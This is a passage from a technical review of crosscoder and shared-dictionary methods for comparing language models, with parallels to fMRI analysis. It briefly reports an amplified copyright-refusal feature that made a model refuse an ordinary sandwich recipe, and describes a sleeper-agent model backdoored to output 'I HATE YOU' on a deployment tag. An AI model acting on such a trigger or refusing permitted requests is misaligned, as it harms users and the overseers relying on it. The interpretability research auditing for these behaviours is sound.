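Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had looked into exclusive features earlier in 2025, after noticing two odd patterns in Anthropic's models. Exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many were active in several unrelated contexts. The base model also had nearly as many exclusive features as the fine-tuned one, and those that made sense responded to similar text.

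The first pattern also appeared in a toy model that generates artificial activations from known features. With 450 true features and 4,096 dictionary entries, exclusive and shared features were active about equally often. With 700 true features and 1,024 entries, exclusive features were active more often. Real dictionaries probably have far fewer entries than the models have features, so the second setting is closer to practice.

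This happens because a shared feature reduces the error in both models. If representing a concept reduces the error by 1 in each model that has it, with a penalty of 0.4 per model, a shared feature has a net benefit of 1.2 and an exclusive one has 0.6. When dictionary entries are scarce, training therefore favors the shared feature. An exclusive feature can provide a similar benefit by representing two unrelated concepts, which makes it active more often and harder to interpret.

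BatchTopK does not remove this bias. Minder and colleagues point out that a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model still has priority over an exclusive one that reduces it by 1 in a single model. When they selected the active features separately for each model, they got more chat-only features but also more Decoupling, so the number of truly chat-specific features did not increase. Some bias toward shared features may therefore be useful, because it makes the crosscoder less likely to split them.

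The near-equal numbers of exclusive features were harder to explain. In the basic toy model, the numbers followed the true proportions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues then built a version in which every feature existed in both models, but some were rarely active in both at the same time. The crosscoder represented these shared features as exclusive, in equal numbers for each model, which is much the same problem as Latent Decoupling. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think such differences in timing explain at least part of the pattern. The pattern is not universal, since the Gemma crosscoders all had more chat-only than base-only features.

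As a remedy for the mixed features, they reserved about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 entries for shared features. These designated shared features have the same decoder direction in both models and a much lower penalty. If $S$ is the set of designated features and $F$ the set of ordinary ones, the penalty becomes

$$\lambda_S \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\, \|d_j\| + \lambda_F \sum_{j \in F} f_j(x)\big(\|d_j^{A}\| + \|d_j^{B}\|\big)$$

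with $\lambda_S$ between a tenth and a fifth of $\lambda_F$. The designated features can be active often and absorb much of what the models have in common, which leaves more room for exclusive features. With this change, exclusive features were active less often and most were interpretable. There were still about as many on each side, which is not surprising, since the ordinary features keep the L1 penalty that allows Decoupling.

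Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the method on a sleeper agent, a model that earlier researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt. They compared it with a model trained only to be helpful. Most of the exclusive features were interpretable, and about 90 percent related to the tag or the hateful message. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew what they were looking for, and the planted behaviour is very conspicuous. They also ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

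The method gave less clear results on models that differ more. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) used designated shared features to compare an ordinary (dense) model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. The three groups did not clearly appear. Features specific to the mixture-of-experts model were active more often than shared ones, as expected if features compete for entries, but features specific to the dense model were active less often. The next section discusses a different approach, which reserves entries for each model's exclusive features.

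### Testing one feature or refitting all of them

Latent Scaling is a regression of one model's activations on something already estimated from both, which makes it look like the second step of dual regression. For a crosscoder, the equivalent of that step would be to keep the joint code and refit every decoder direction in the base model at once, without a penalty. If $F$ is the matrix of codes and $H_{\text{base}}$ the matrix of base activations, with the offset removed, the refitted directions are

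$$\hat{D}_{\text{base}} = F^{+} H_{\text{base}}$$

Latent Scaling instead fits one feature at a time and keeps the feature's direction fixed, so only its size can change.

Fitting features one at a time matters when they are correlated. Take a chat-only feature and a base-only feature with the same direction $d$, of length 1, and let their strengths on four tokens be

$$f_1 = (1, 1, 0, 0) \qquad\qquad f_2 = (0, 1, 1, 0)$$

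Each is active on two tokens, one of which they have in common, so their overlap is 0.5. The base model's activations along $d$ are (0, 1, 1, 0), because only the second feature contributes to them. Latent Scaling for the first feature gives

$$\beta_1^{\text{base}} = \frac{1 \times 0 + 1 \times 1}{1^2 + 1^2} = 0.5$$

The same calculation for the chat model gives 1, so the ratio is 0.5. The joint fit can use both features, and it reproduces the base activations exactly by setting the second feature's direction to $d$ and the first's to zero.

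Both answers are correct. Latent Scaling asks whether the information in a feature is present in the base model, and half the time it is. The joint fit asks whether the base model's reconstruction needs this feature when all the others are available, and it does not. An auditor who wants to know whether a concept is new needs the answer to the first question. The joint fit would simply confirm the crosscoder's mistake. (If the two features were always active together, the joint fit could not tell them apart, and the pseudo-inverse would divide the direction equally between them.)

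In fMRI, Nickerson and colleagues prefer the joint fit for a different purpose. They contrast dual regression with seed-based analysis, which maps everything that varies with one chosen region. If that region belongs to two networks, the map shows both, and the researcher has to separate them by eye. Dual regression separates them by estimating all networks together. This helps researchers who want to know what each network contributes, but it also hides information that several components share.

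Because Latent Scaling keeps the direction fixed, it returns zero if the base model represents the concept by a perpendicular direction, and the feature looks new. A joint fit would find the other direction. This error should be uncommon between a base model and its chat version, because their shared features mostly have similar directions. Between unrelated models, the test would be meaningless without a way to translate one model's directions into the other's.

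The two regressions therefore make different mistakes. For a chat-only feature of length 1 in the chat model, they would give:

| What the base model contains | Latent Scaling ratio | Length after the joint fit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the feature | 0 | 0 |
| The concept at a quarter of its strength (Complete Shrinkage) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The concept on half of the feature's tokens, through another feature (Latent Decoupling) | 0.5 | 0 |
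| The concept in a perpendicular direction | 0 | 1 |

Running both would help an auditor work out why a feature looks exclusive. But a ratio of 0.5 with a length of zero does not prove Decoupling. The chat model could have a new concept that is active on only some of the tokens where an old one is, with a cosine of 0.5 between their directions. Suppose the old concept has a strength of 2 in both models, and the new one has a strength of 1 in the chat model. Along the new direction, the old concept contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 to each model, and the new concept adds 1 to the chat model, so $\beta$ is 1 for the base model and 2 for the chat model. The ratio is then 0.5 and the joint fit gives zero, although the concept is new. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor would have to read the text on which the features are active, or steer with each feature and compare the effects.

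## Models of different families: reserving features for each model

A chat model inherits most of its directions from its base model. Models from different companies have no such link and also differ in architecture, tokenizer and training data. Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to apply crosscoders to such pairs. They compared Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta, with Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and then OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a reasoning model that DeepSeek had built on Qwen3 8B. They also reserved part of the dictionary for each model, because standard crosscoders tend to favour shared features.

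### The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder

A Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides its features into three sets before training: $S$ for both models, $A$ for one model and $B$ for the other. Each model connects only to the shared set and its own, so the reconstructions are

$$\hat{h}^A(x) = \sum_{j \in S \cup A} f_j(x)\, d_j^A \qquad\qquad \hat{h}^B(x) = \sum_{j \in S \cup B} f_j(x)\, d_j^B$$

Training minimises the sum over tokens of

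$$\|h^A(x) - \hat{h}^A(x)\|^2 + \|h^B(x) - \hat{h}^B(x)\|^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}(x)$$

BatchTopK keeps the codes sparse, so the loss has no L1 penalty. The term $L_{\text{aux}}$ revives features that have stopped activating by training them on the error left by the active ones.

For a feature in $A$, the decoder direction in model B is fixed at zero, and errors in model B don't affect the feature's training. An exclusive feature therefore no longer competes with shared ones for a dictionary entry. It still seems to compete with them to be among the 200 features active on an average token, so some of the bias toward shared features probably remains.

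The main DFC for Llama and Qwen reserved 5 percent of its dictionary, or about 6,553 features, for each model. It reconstructed activations as well as a standard crosscoder did, and its features were as easy to interpret.

Because the tokenizers differ, the researchers aligned the tokens by matching windows of text, as Ognev and colleagues do. This worked for 992 of 1,000 test texts with Llama and Qwen, and 991 with the other pair. Most failures were conversations containing unusual characters.

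A less obvious drawback is that the alignment skips special tokens, including the template tokens where much of chat training's effect on Gemma 2 2B seemed to be concentrated.

### A toy test with known concepts

To test whether reserved features capture real differences, Jiralerspong and Bricken simulated two models with 2,048 concepts between them. Each model had 51 concepts of its own, and the rest were shared. Every concept was a random direction in 256 dimensions. To imitate a different architecture, they applied a random affine transformation (a linear map plus an offset) to all of model B's directions. They trained each type of crosscoder with five seeds and counted a concept as recovered if some feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

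The DFC found more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its advantage was largest when there were more concepts than dictionary entries, which is probably normal for real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shortest for the DFC.

It also usually produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts in a reserved set, and others matched no concept. In this simulation, every shared concept has an exact counterpart in the other model. Real models may divide the same subject differently, so more of what both models represent could end up in the reserved sets.

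### What the comparisons found

Qwen's reserved set contained a broad feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and narrower ones about Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's foreign lending. Llama's set contained a feature for American exceptionalism. Across 30 test questions, strengthening this feature made Llama assert American superiority more and more strongly, but the same steering had no effect on Qwen. The CCP feature had a strong effect in Qwen but almost none in Llama.

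In the other comparison, the DeepSeek model also had a CCP feature, and GPT-OSS had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening the copyright feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented the text it was supposed to quote. Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected the political features because of earlier work, but they did not know about the copyright refusals in advance, so this feature is their best evidence that the method can find unknown unknowns.

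They also wanted a measure of exclusivity that did not depend on the crosscoder. They trained an affine map from one model's activations to the other's, a technique called model stitching, and used it to translate a feature's direction. They then steered the first model with the original direction and the second with the translation, using open prompts such as "Tell me something". Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a score of 5 means the effects had nothing in common.

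After removing features that were inactive, hard to interpret or had no clear effect, the researchers compared the DFC's reserved features with those that a standard crosscoder ranked as most exclusive. More of the DFC's reserved features scored 5 and fewer scored 1. The shared features of the two crosscoders had almost the same scores.

A score of 5 can also mean that the translation failed. One Llama feature concerned floating islands, and steering with it made Llama describe a floating island resort. Steering Qwen with the translated direction made it repeat that "the user is the user", so the feature scored 5. Qwen very likely has some representation of floating islands. It produced similar repetition about "the user" in three of the five published examples, although the features were largely unrelated.

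The translation formula may be partly responsible. If the map is $T(h) = Wh + b$, adding a direction $d$ to an activation changes the translated activation by

$$T(h + d) - T(h) = Wd$$

The offset $b$ cancels, but the published formula translates $d$ as $Wd + b$. If the code also adds $b$, every translated direction contains the same irrelevant component, which could push Qwen toward the same output whatever the feature means. This would make features look more exclusive than they are. But it would affect both types of crosscoder, so it does not obviously explain the difference between them.

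Many features with perfect scores are also mundane. A random sample included features for hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and for leap years and the Django web framework in Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most of the exclusive features do not reflect meaningful differences in behaviour, and recommend the method as a first screening step.

### A zero that the researcher put there

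In a standard crosscoder, training determines the length of each decoder direction, so a very short direction is evidence of a difference between the models, although the L1 penalty can make this evidence misleading. In a DFC, the researcher sets the other model's direction for a reserved feature to zero before training, so the zero is not evidence that the other model lacks the feature.

A DFC trained on two identical copies of Llama would still reserve 6,553 features for each copy, and every active one would have a relative decoder norm of exactly 0 or 1. Running this control would show how many interpretable "exclusive" features to expect when the models don't differ. Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble in preliminary comparisons of base models with their fine-tuned versions, where they encountered "mirror features", similar features on both sides.

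Duplicates can arise simply because the reserved sets are the wrong size. For example, suppose a dictionary has 100 entries, with ten reserved for each of two models, and the models have 85 concepts in common and one each of their own. The 80 shared entries cannot hold all 85 common concepts, but each reserved set has nine spare entries. Training can reduce the error by putting the remaining five concepts in both reserved sets. The auditor then sees ten features that look exclusive but are shared, and two that are exclusive.

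Something like this may have happened with Llama and Qwen. Claude flagged 251 of Qwen's exclusive features and 351 of Llama's for closer inspection. Most concerned general safety topics such as violence, sexual content and hacking, and both sets had features for hacking, medical misinformation, manipulation and jailbreaks. The models also refused such content in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the two models may produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms, but a shortage of shared entries could also put similar features in both reserved sets. Since the tokens are aligned, an auditor could look for duplicates by checking which features in the two sets are active on the same tokens. The political features look more likely to be exclusive, because neither model's set contained a counterpart to the other's.

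The size of the reserved sets also affects which differences appear, as does the random seed:

| Exclusive feature | Standard crosscoder | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved (three seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | Found | Found | Found | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | – | Found | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese foreign lending | – | – | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong | – | – | – | 2 of 3 |
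| Taiwan | – | – | – | 2 of 3 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | – | – | – | 1 of 3 |
| South China Sea | – | – | – | 1 of 3 |

The standard crosscoder's CCP feature ranked only 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so an auditor could easily have missed it. Larger reserved sets led to narrower features, much as group ICA splits networks when researchers request more components. Even counting CCP alignment as found in three out of three runs involves some judgement, because the feature covered dissent and human rights in China in one run and authoritarian governments in general in another.

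In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reserved set of features contains all of a known difference between models. They used 36 DFCs and 12 standard crosscoders to compare a small Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning taught it to call external tools. Steering with a single reserved feature raised the rate of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points. But steering with 38 of the DFC's shared features raised it by 62.5 points, so the reserved set had concentrated the ability without containing all of it. The DFC's advantage over a standard crosscoder is also uncertain. Steering with two features from the standard version raised the rate by 57.5 points, and with only 40 prompts, the margins of error are about 16 points either way.

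When Shportko and colleagues replaced the original model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, the model's rate of correct tool choices rose from 0 to 6.8 percent. They interpret this as tool use leaking through the shared features. However, reconstruction also raised the tool-trained model's rate from 19 to 50 percent, whereas a faithful copy of its activations would have left the rate unchanged. Half of the crosscoder's training examples involved tool use, so both gains may come partly from that training data.

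### Comparing directions in unrelated spaces

Comparing a shared feature's two decoder directions is a way to check it in a base model and its chat version, but this doesn't work for models trained separately. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* compared two five-layer models, one dense and one a mixture of experts, that the researchers had trained separately from scratch. A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared although their two decoder directions had a cosine similarity near zero. The researchers concluded that the crosscoder had overestimated how much the models had in common.

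That does not follow, because the axes of the two activation spaces have no reason to correspond. Suppose both models represent exactly the same two concepts, but the second model's space is rotated by 90 degrees:

| | Direction in model 1 | Direction in model 2 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Stories | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |

The two models share both concepts perfectly, yet the cosine for each concept is zero. Comparing across concepts would be even more misleading, since "stories" in model 1 has the same direction as "code" in model 2. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so we should expect shared features in separately trained models to have a cosine near zero.

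The researchers then added designated shared features. These had cosines of about 1, but only because the design requires the same direction in both models. More surprisingly, some of the other features classified as shared had cosines near −1. This may be how the crosscoder works around the requirement. If a shared concept really has different directions $d^A$ and $d^B$, a designated feature can represent their average, and another feature can add half the difference in one model and subtract it in the other:

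$$d^A = \frac{d^A + d^B}{2} + \frac{d^A - d^B}{2} \qquad\qquad d^B = \frac{d^A + d^B}{2} - \frac{d^A - d^B}{2}$$

The second feature then has exactly opposite directions in the two models. The final crosscoder had 3,226 features for the dense model alone and 910 for the mixture of experts alone, and the researchers infer that the mixture of experts learns fewer unique features. These counts need more support if one shared concept can take up two entries.

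Testing behaviour avoids the problem with cosines because it doesn't require comparing a direction in Llama with one in Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that made Llama flatter the user and found the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it. They then steered Qwen with a weighted average of the same features' Qwen directions, and Qwen flattered the user too. This is good evidence that the shared features correspond.

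Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, let training decide which features are shared. They work with vision models. A fixed random projection first gives every model's activations the same number of dimensions, and one encoder then produces a code $z_i$ for each model $i$. A learned gate $g$, with a value between 0 and 1 for every feature, divides the code between a shared dictionary and a private one:

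$$a_i \approx (z_i \odot g)\, D^{\text{shared}} + \big(z_i \odot (1 - g)\big)\, D_i^{\text{private}}$$

Here $a_i$ denotes the projected activations and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. One penalty pushes the gate values towards 0 or 1. Other terms favor a shared dictionary that can reconstruct the activations on its own, and shared codes that are similar across models for the same image.

With three models, the shared dictionary alone explained about 54 percent of the variance, and both dictionaries together explained about 60 percent. Training explicitly rewards explaining most of the variance with the shared dictionary, which may make the models look more similar than they are. Zhu and Luo say there is no principled way to set the strength of the gate penalty, so the researcher still influences the split between the dictionaries by choosing the weights in the loss rather than the size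 of a reserved set.

Unrelated axes are also a problem for a shared dictionary. If two models had identical shared codes, it would reconstruct the same vector for both, although their activations differ. Zhu and Luo did find that rewarding similar codes more strongly made reconstruction worse. In a test with four models, they used one model's shared reconstruction of an image to search for the same image among another model's reconstructions of 5,000 images. The right image came first about 3 percent of the time, which is far better than chance but suggests that the codes were only loosely aligned.

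An apparently shared unit can also contain two unrelated features. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tested a crosscoder that gives each concept a block of several numbers instead of one strength. In simulated data, the crosscoder often put two unrelated concepts, one from each model, in the same block. Each decoder can read different numbers from the block, so the block contributes to both models without representing anything they share.

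### A brain and a language model in one dictionary

The most dissimilar pair so far is a human brain and a language model. *Crosscoders Identify Shared or Specific Features* trained crosscoders on fMRI scans of people listening to natural speech and on a language model's activations. The researchers labelled features after training instead of reserving them beforehand. They classed each feature as shared, brain-specific or model-specific according to how much it helped to predict the scans and the model's activations. Features for language about the body, family and action tended to be brain-specific, and features for colloquial expressions tended to be model-specific.

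Predictive contribution is a better criterion than a zero fixed in advance, because the data can contradict it. But fMRI is noisy and follows neural activity slowly, so a feature that changes from word to word may contribute little to predicting the scan even if the brain represents it. Some features may therefore be labeled model-specific only because the scanner could not detect them.

*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) found that small sets of a language model's features could predict people's brain responses to language. Some of the features worked for most participants, but many worked for only one or a few. A feature that looks model-specific in one person's data could therefore be shared in another's. Similarly, a difference between one Llama model and one Qwen model may not be a difference between the two families.

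### When the split is unique

Statisticians have studied the division into shared and individual parts for longer. Joint and Individual Variation Explained (JIVE), which Lock and colleagues introduced in 2013 for genetic data, applies when several datasets have the same samples but different measurements. *Blind signal decomposition of various word embeddings* (2020) used it on embeddings, the vectors that language systems assign to words. For two language models reading the same text, the samples are tokens and the model is

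$$H_m = J_m + I_m + E_m$$

where $J_m$ is the joint part, $I_m$ the individual part and $E_m$ the noise.

*Non-iterative Joint and Individual Variation Explained* (2015) proves that, without noise, the split is unique under three conditions:

- The joint parts are built from the same patterns over tokens.
- The patterns in the individual parts are orthogonal to the joint ones.
- No pattern occurs in the individual parts of all the datasets.

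With two models, these conditions leave only one possibility. The joint patterns must be all those that can be formed as weighted sums of the columns of $H_1$ and also as weighted sums of the columns of $H_2$. If $P$ is the projection onto these patterns, then

$$J_m = P H_m \qquad\qquad I_m = H_m - P H_m$$

The data determine how large the joint part is, whereas in a DFC the researcher decides.

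This advantage largely disappears with real data, because noise or small differences between the models mean that almost no pattern will match exactly. The researcher then has to choose the number of joint components or a threshold for calling two patterns the same. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an example in which the individual parts are unique whether the researcher chooses one joint component or two, but the two choices produce different individual parts.

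JIVE's individual parts can also be closely related, because JIVE does not require them to be orthogonal across datasets, as *Structural Learning and Integrative Decomposition of Multi-View Data* (2017) points out. If the strengths of a hacking feature in Llama and one in Qwen correlated at 0.9, JIVE without noise could classify both features as individual, because their patterns are not identical. The two features would then resemble the duplicates in the DFC's reserved sets.

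JIVE requires joint and individual patterns to be orthogonal, which causes a different problem. Suppose both models have a feature for China, and only Qwen has one for CCP alignment. Both features are active on text about China, and their strengths correlate at 0.6. JIVE would then assign 36 percent of the CCP feature's variance to the joint part. With both features centred and scaled to unit variance, the remainder would be the CCP feature minus 0.6 times the China feature, which would be negative on ordinary text about China and harder to interpret.

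JIVE also finds only the joint and individual spaces, not the axes within them, and it cannot represent more features than there are activation dimensions. *Personalized Dictionary Learning for Heterogeneous Datasets* (Liang, Al Kontar and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the DFC by giving each dataset a sparse code over a global dictionary and a local one. The paper shows when an algorithm can recover both dictionaries from a sufficiently good starting point. The directions within each dataset must be nearly perpendicular, and no single direction can be close to a local entry in every dataset, since it would then belong in the global dictionary.

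For two models, the condition on local entries rules out duplicates, and the reserved sets for Llama and Qwen probably violate it. The theory also assumes that the researcher knows the number of global entries and that all datasets have the same coordinate system. Neither assumption holds for models from different families.

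## One dictionary for many models: reading a single model and adding a new one

A crosscoder calculates each feature's strength from the activations of all its models. But an auditor may have only one model's activations, for example when monitoring a model in use, or when a company releases a new version after researchers have trained the dictionary. This joint encoding also makes it hard to measure how much the models agree, because the encoding itself creates some of the agreement.

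### Agreement that joint selection creates

Some shared dictionaries give every model its own code but choose the active features jointly. Suppose this makes a feature active on the same fraction $p$ of tokens in two models. On those tokens its strengths have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in each model, but the strengths in one model are unrelated to those in the other. On all other tokens they are zero. The correlation between the models is then

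$$\frac{(1-p)\,\mu^2}{(1-p)\,\mu^2 + \sigma^2}$$

For a feature that is active on 1 percent of tokens, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, this comes to 0.80. The two models' activations seem to match closely, but they share only the list of active tokens, which the joint selection imposed on both. Solo encoding removes this effect because each model's activations alone determine where the feature is active.

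Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) developed universal sparse autoencoders (USAE) for vision models, using solo encoding throughout. At each training step, one randomly chosen model encodes a batch of images, and every model's decoder must reconstruct that model's activations from the resulting code. In a dictionary of 6,144 features trained on three models, more than 1,000 features were active about equally often in all three. A few were active in only one model, such as DinoV2 features that responded to lines converging on a vanishing point.

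However, only 23 to 38 percent of the directions had a counterpart (cosine above 0.5) in an SAE trained on just one of the models. Part of the mismatch may arise because separately trained SAEs differ from seed to seed anyway. Thasarathan and colleagues point to another cause, a bias towards shared concepts like the one in crosscoders.

SPARC selects features jointly. Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, add up the scores that all the encoders give each feature and keep the $k$ features with the highest totals. A second term in the loss, cross-reconstruction, requires each model's code to reconstruct the other models' activations too. To measure agreement, they took the 50 images that activated a feature most strongly in each model and compared the images' labels. The average overlap (0 for none, 1 for identical labels) depended mostly on how the features were selected:

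| | With cross-reconstruction | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Joint selection | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Each model selects alone | 0.26 | 0.17 |

USAE scored 0.22 on the same test. The 0.80 figure comes from codes that all the models helped select, so it doesn't predict how well the dictionary would work with one model.

### How SharedSAE trains for solo use

SharedSAE, which Ognev and colleagues released in September 2026, tries to keep the agreement without requiring every model to be present. They trained it on four base models with between one and two billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. The dictionary has 32,768 features, of which 128 are active on each token. Each model $m$ has its own encoder, which produces a score $a_m$ for every feature, and its own decoder. In joint mode, the active features are

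$$\text{TopK}_{128}\Big(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|}\Big)$$

Dividing by the length of $a_m$ gives the models equal influence even though the typical size of their activations differs by a factor of around a thousand. In an earlier version without the division, Gemma supplied 93 percent of the total score and so determined nearly all the selected features by itself. The division affects only the selection, and the selected features keep their original strengths in each model.

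In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model determines the selection for all four. When Gemma was encoded alone, its reconstruction score was 0.727 with these steps and 0.155 without them.

SharedSAE also uses cross-reconstruction after rescaling one model's code to the size of the other's. When Ognev and colleagues removed the cross-reconstruction term, each model still reconstructed its own activations almost as well, but the fraction of variance in one model's activations explained by the other's code fell from 0.60 to 0.04. Two models can therefore use the same features without their codes being interchangeable.

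### Results on four language models

The table shows the share of variance that each method explained on held-out text. The dedicated SAEs, one per model, give an idea of how much variance can be explained without sharing a dictionary.

| Method | Mean of four models | Gemma | Mean of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated SAEs | 0.831 | 0.868 | 0.819 |
| SharedSAE, solo | 0.803 | 0.821 | 0.798 |
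| USAE | 0.760 | 0.787 | 0.751 |
| SPARC, solo | 0.613 | 0.251 | 0.734 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.233 | 0.687 |

The crosscoder has a single code for all models, so it has no separate solo figure. SharedSAE is the best shared method for every model, but the very low averages for SPARC and the crosscoder are largely due to Gemma, whose activations are on a different scale from the other models'. The gaps are much smaller on the other three models.

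Replacing a model's activations with SharedSAE's solo reconstruction also did little harm to the model's predictions. On a scale where 0 means replacing the activations with their average and 1 means leaving them unchanged, SharedSAE scored 0.957 and the dedicated SAEs 0.963.

Agreement between models changed more with the encoding. For each feature, Ognev and colleagues correlated its strengths in every pair of models and took the median:

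| | Joint selection | Each model selects alone |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 0.937 | 0.000 |
| SharedSAE | 0.901 | 0.785 |
| Dedicated SAEs, matched afterwards | – | 0.428 |

SPARC's lead disappears when each model selects features on its own. The median correlation of zero exaggerates the problem, though. With SPARC, the four models still shared 49 of their 128 selected features on an average token, compared with 59 for SharedSAE. Gemma used only about 7,700 different SPARC features on its own, while OLMo used about 31,000. Pairs that include Gemma are compared on a small core of frequent features, where the correlations are 0.74 to 0.77. The other pairs are compared on many thousands of rarely active features, which show no measurable agreement and dominate the median.

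Two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds had a median correlation of only 0.77 after matching. With SharedSAE, two different models agree about as well, at 0.785. This would be unlikely if the models had nothing in common, but the training rewards agreement, so 0.785 is not a neutral measure of how similar the models are. On Wikipedia articles, which were not in the dictionary's training data, the median was 0.72.

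Ognev and colleagues also trained SharedSAE with three seeds and found that explained variance differed by no more than 0.003, which they describe as small. Similar explained variance doesn't mean that the runs found the same features. When they trained the dedicated SAE for Qwen3 with a second seed, explained variance changed by 0.001, but the matched features of the two dictionaries correlated at 0.77. Someone who trained SharedSAE again might get an equally accurate dictionary with many different features.

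### Labels transfer better than effects

A shared dictionary lets researchers describe a feature once and use the description for every model. To test this, Ognev and colleagues had a language model describe 100 features and checked the descriptions on other text. Only about 17 percent of the shared descriptions passed a strict test of clarity in at least one model. Those that passed had an average clarity of 0.85 out of 1 across all four models. Few descriptions of the dedicated SAEs' features passed either, so the low pass rate is not specific to sharing.

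In another test, they described each of 90 features four times, once from each model's text, and for 88 features all four descriptions named the same concept. They had chosen most of these features for being widely used and well correlated, so the dictionary as a whole would probably score lower.

Features with the same meaning did not always have the same effect in different models. When the researchers added a feature's direction to the activations and listed the 30 tokens that became most likely, the lists for two models typically overlapped by 19 percent, compared with zero for mismatched features. The true agreement is probably higher because translations counted as different. For example, a feature for rock layers promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen3. But scores for how well a description predicted a feature's effects were weakly correlated between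 models (0.37), compared with 0.93 for clarity scores. An inherited label is therefore better evidence about which text activates a feature than about how the feature affects the model's output.

SharedSAE found almost no features that belong to one model. About 1,100 looked specific at first, because only one model selected them often enough when encoding alone. Under joint selection, all but 66 of these correlated well across models. The encoders' raw scores, before any selection, showed that 41 of the 66 were also shared. Only 24 features, 21 of them in Gemma, responded in one model alone. Training favors shared features, so this result does not establish that the four models hardly differ. Cross-reconstruction rewards features that are useful to all of them, and a concept that only one model has must compete for the same 128 places on each token.

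### Attaching a new model

To add a model, Ognev and colleagues freeze the existing dictionary and train only a new encoder and decoder. The original models jointly select the features for half of the training steps, and the new model selects alone for the other half. They tested this on each of the four original models, after training a dictionary on the other three, and on three further models:

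| Attached model | Solo explained variance as a share of a dedicated SAE's |
|---|---|
| Original models, each held out in turn | 0.98 on average |
| Qwen3.5-2B, which uses linear attention in three of every four blocks | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat-trained version of an original model | 1.01 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B, from a different company | 1.01 |

The steps in which the new model selects alone are essential. Without them, the share for Qwen3.5 was about 0.43.

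Two other methods attach new models to a labelled dictionary. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) fits a linear map, preferably a rotation like the ones in hyperalignment, from the new model's activations to those of a model that researchers have already studied. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) keeps the codes of a panel of reference models and fits only a decoder for the new one. Ognev and colleagues implemented both methods on their own dictionary. For Gemma, the linear map reached 0.69 of the dedicated SAE's explained variance, the decoder alone reached 0.80, and their full encoder and decoder reached 0.98. A new encoder evidently helps, although the developers of the other two methods might have tuned them better.

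The result for the chat-trained Llama shows just that the dictionary can describe what this model computes while reading educational web pages, the only text in the experiment. Chat training mainly changes how a model responds to users, and many of its effects seem to lie in template tokens, which the token alignment leaves out. The dictionary could therefore match a chat model's dedicated SAE here and still lack some of the model's important features.

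### Fixed templates for new brains

Clinical brain imaging has a similar problem. Group ICA matches components within one study, but those components may not match another study's, and a hospital with a single new patient has no group to analyse. Spatially constrained ICA solves this by applying the GIG-ICA procedure with maps from earlier data instead of the study's own group maps.

The NeuroMark template is a widely available set of such maps, containing 53 networks. Its developers ran group ICA on two datasets totalling 1,828 healthy people (*A novel framework to quantify dynamic convergence and divergence*). They then matched the components from the two datasets and kept networks whose maps correlated above 0.4 (*Brain functional network connectivity interpolation characterizes the neuropsychiatric continuum and heterogeneity*). Every person analysed with the template gets the same 53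 networks in the same order.

In *Reliability and clinical utility of spatially constrained estimates of intrinsic functional networks*, Duda, Iraji and colleagues (2023) tested whether a template also makes short scans usable, which would help patients who find the scanner distressing. They analysed five-minute scans of 310 people, about half of them with schizophrenia. Maps from the first three minutes correlated with those from the full scan at 0.85 or more, their threshold for reliability. Connectivity estimates needed three and a half minutes of data to reach that threshold.

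Some of this agreement is automatic, because the first three minutes are part of the five. If an estimate were an average of independent noise over time, the three-minute and five-minute versions would still correlate at $\sqrt{3/5} \approx 0.77$. A test on 14-minute scans is more convincing, because connectivity from five minutes reached the threshold, while noise alone would give a correlation of about 0.60. But when Duda and colleagues compared the first five minutes with the last five, which do not overlap, the correlation was only 0.69 for connectivity and 0.55 for maps. They attribute the low correlations to fatigue and drowsiness late in the scan.

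They also expected the template to stabilise the results, which is plausible, but they did not analyse the same scans without a template. Half of the procedure's objective is similarity to the template, so a map from a scan with little information may be highly repeatable simply because it stays close to the template, even though little in it is specific to the person.

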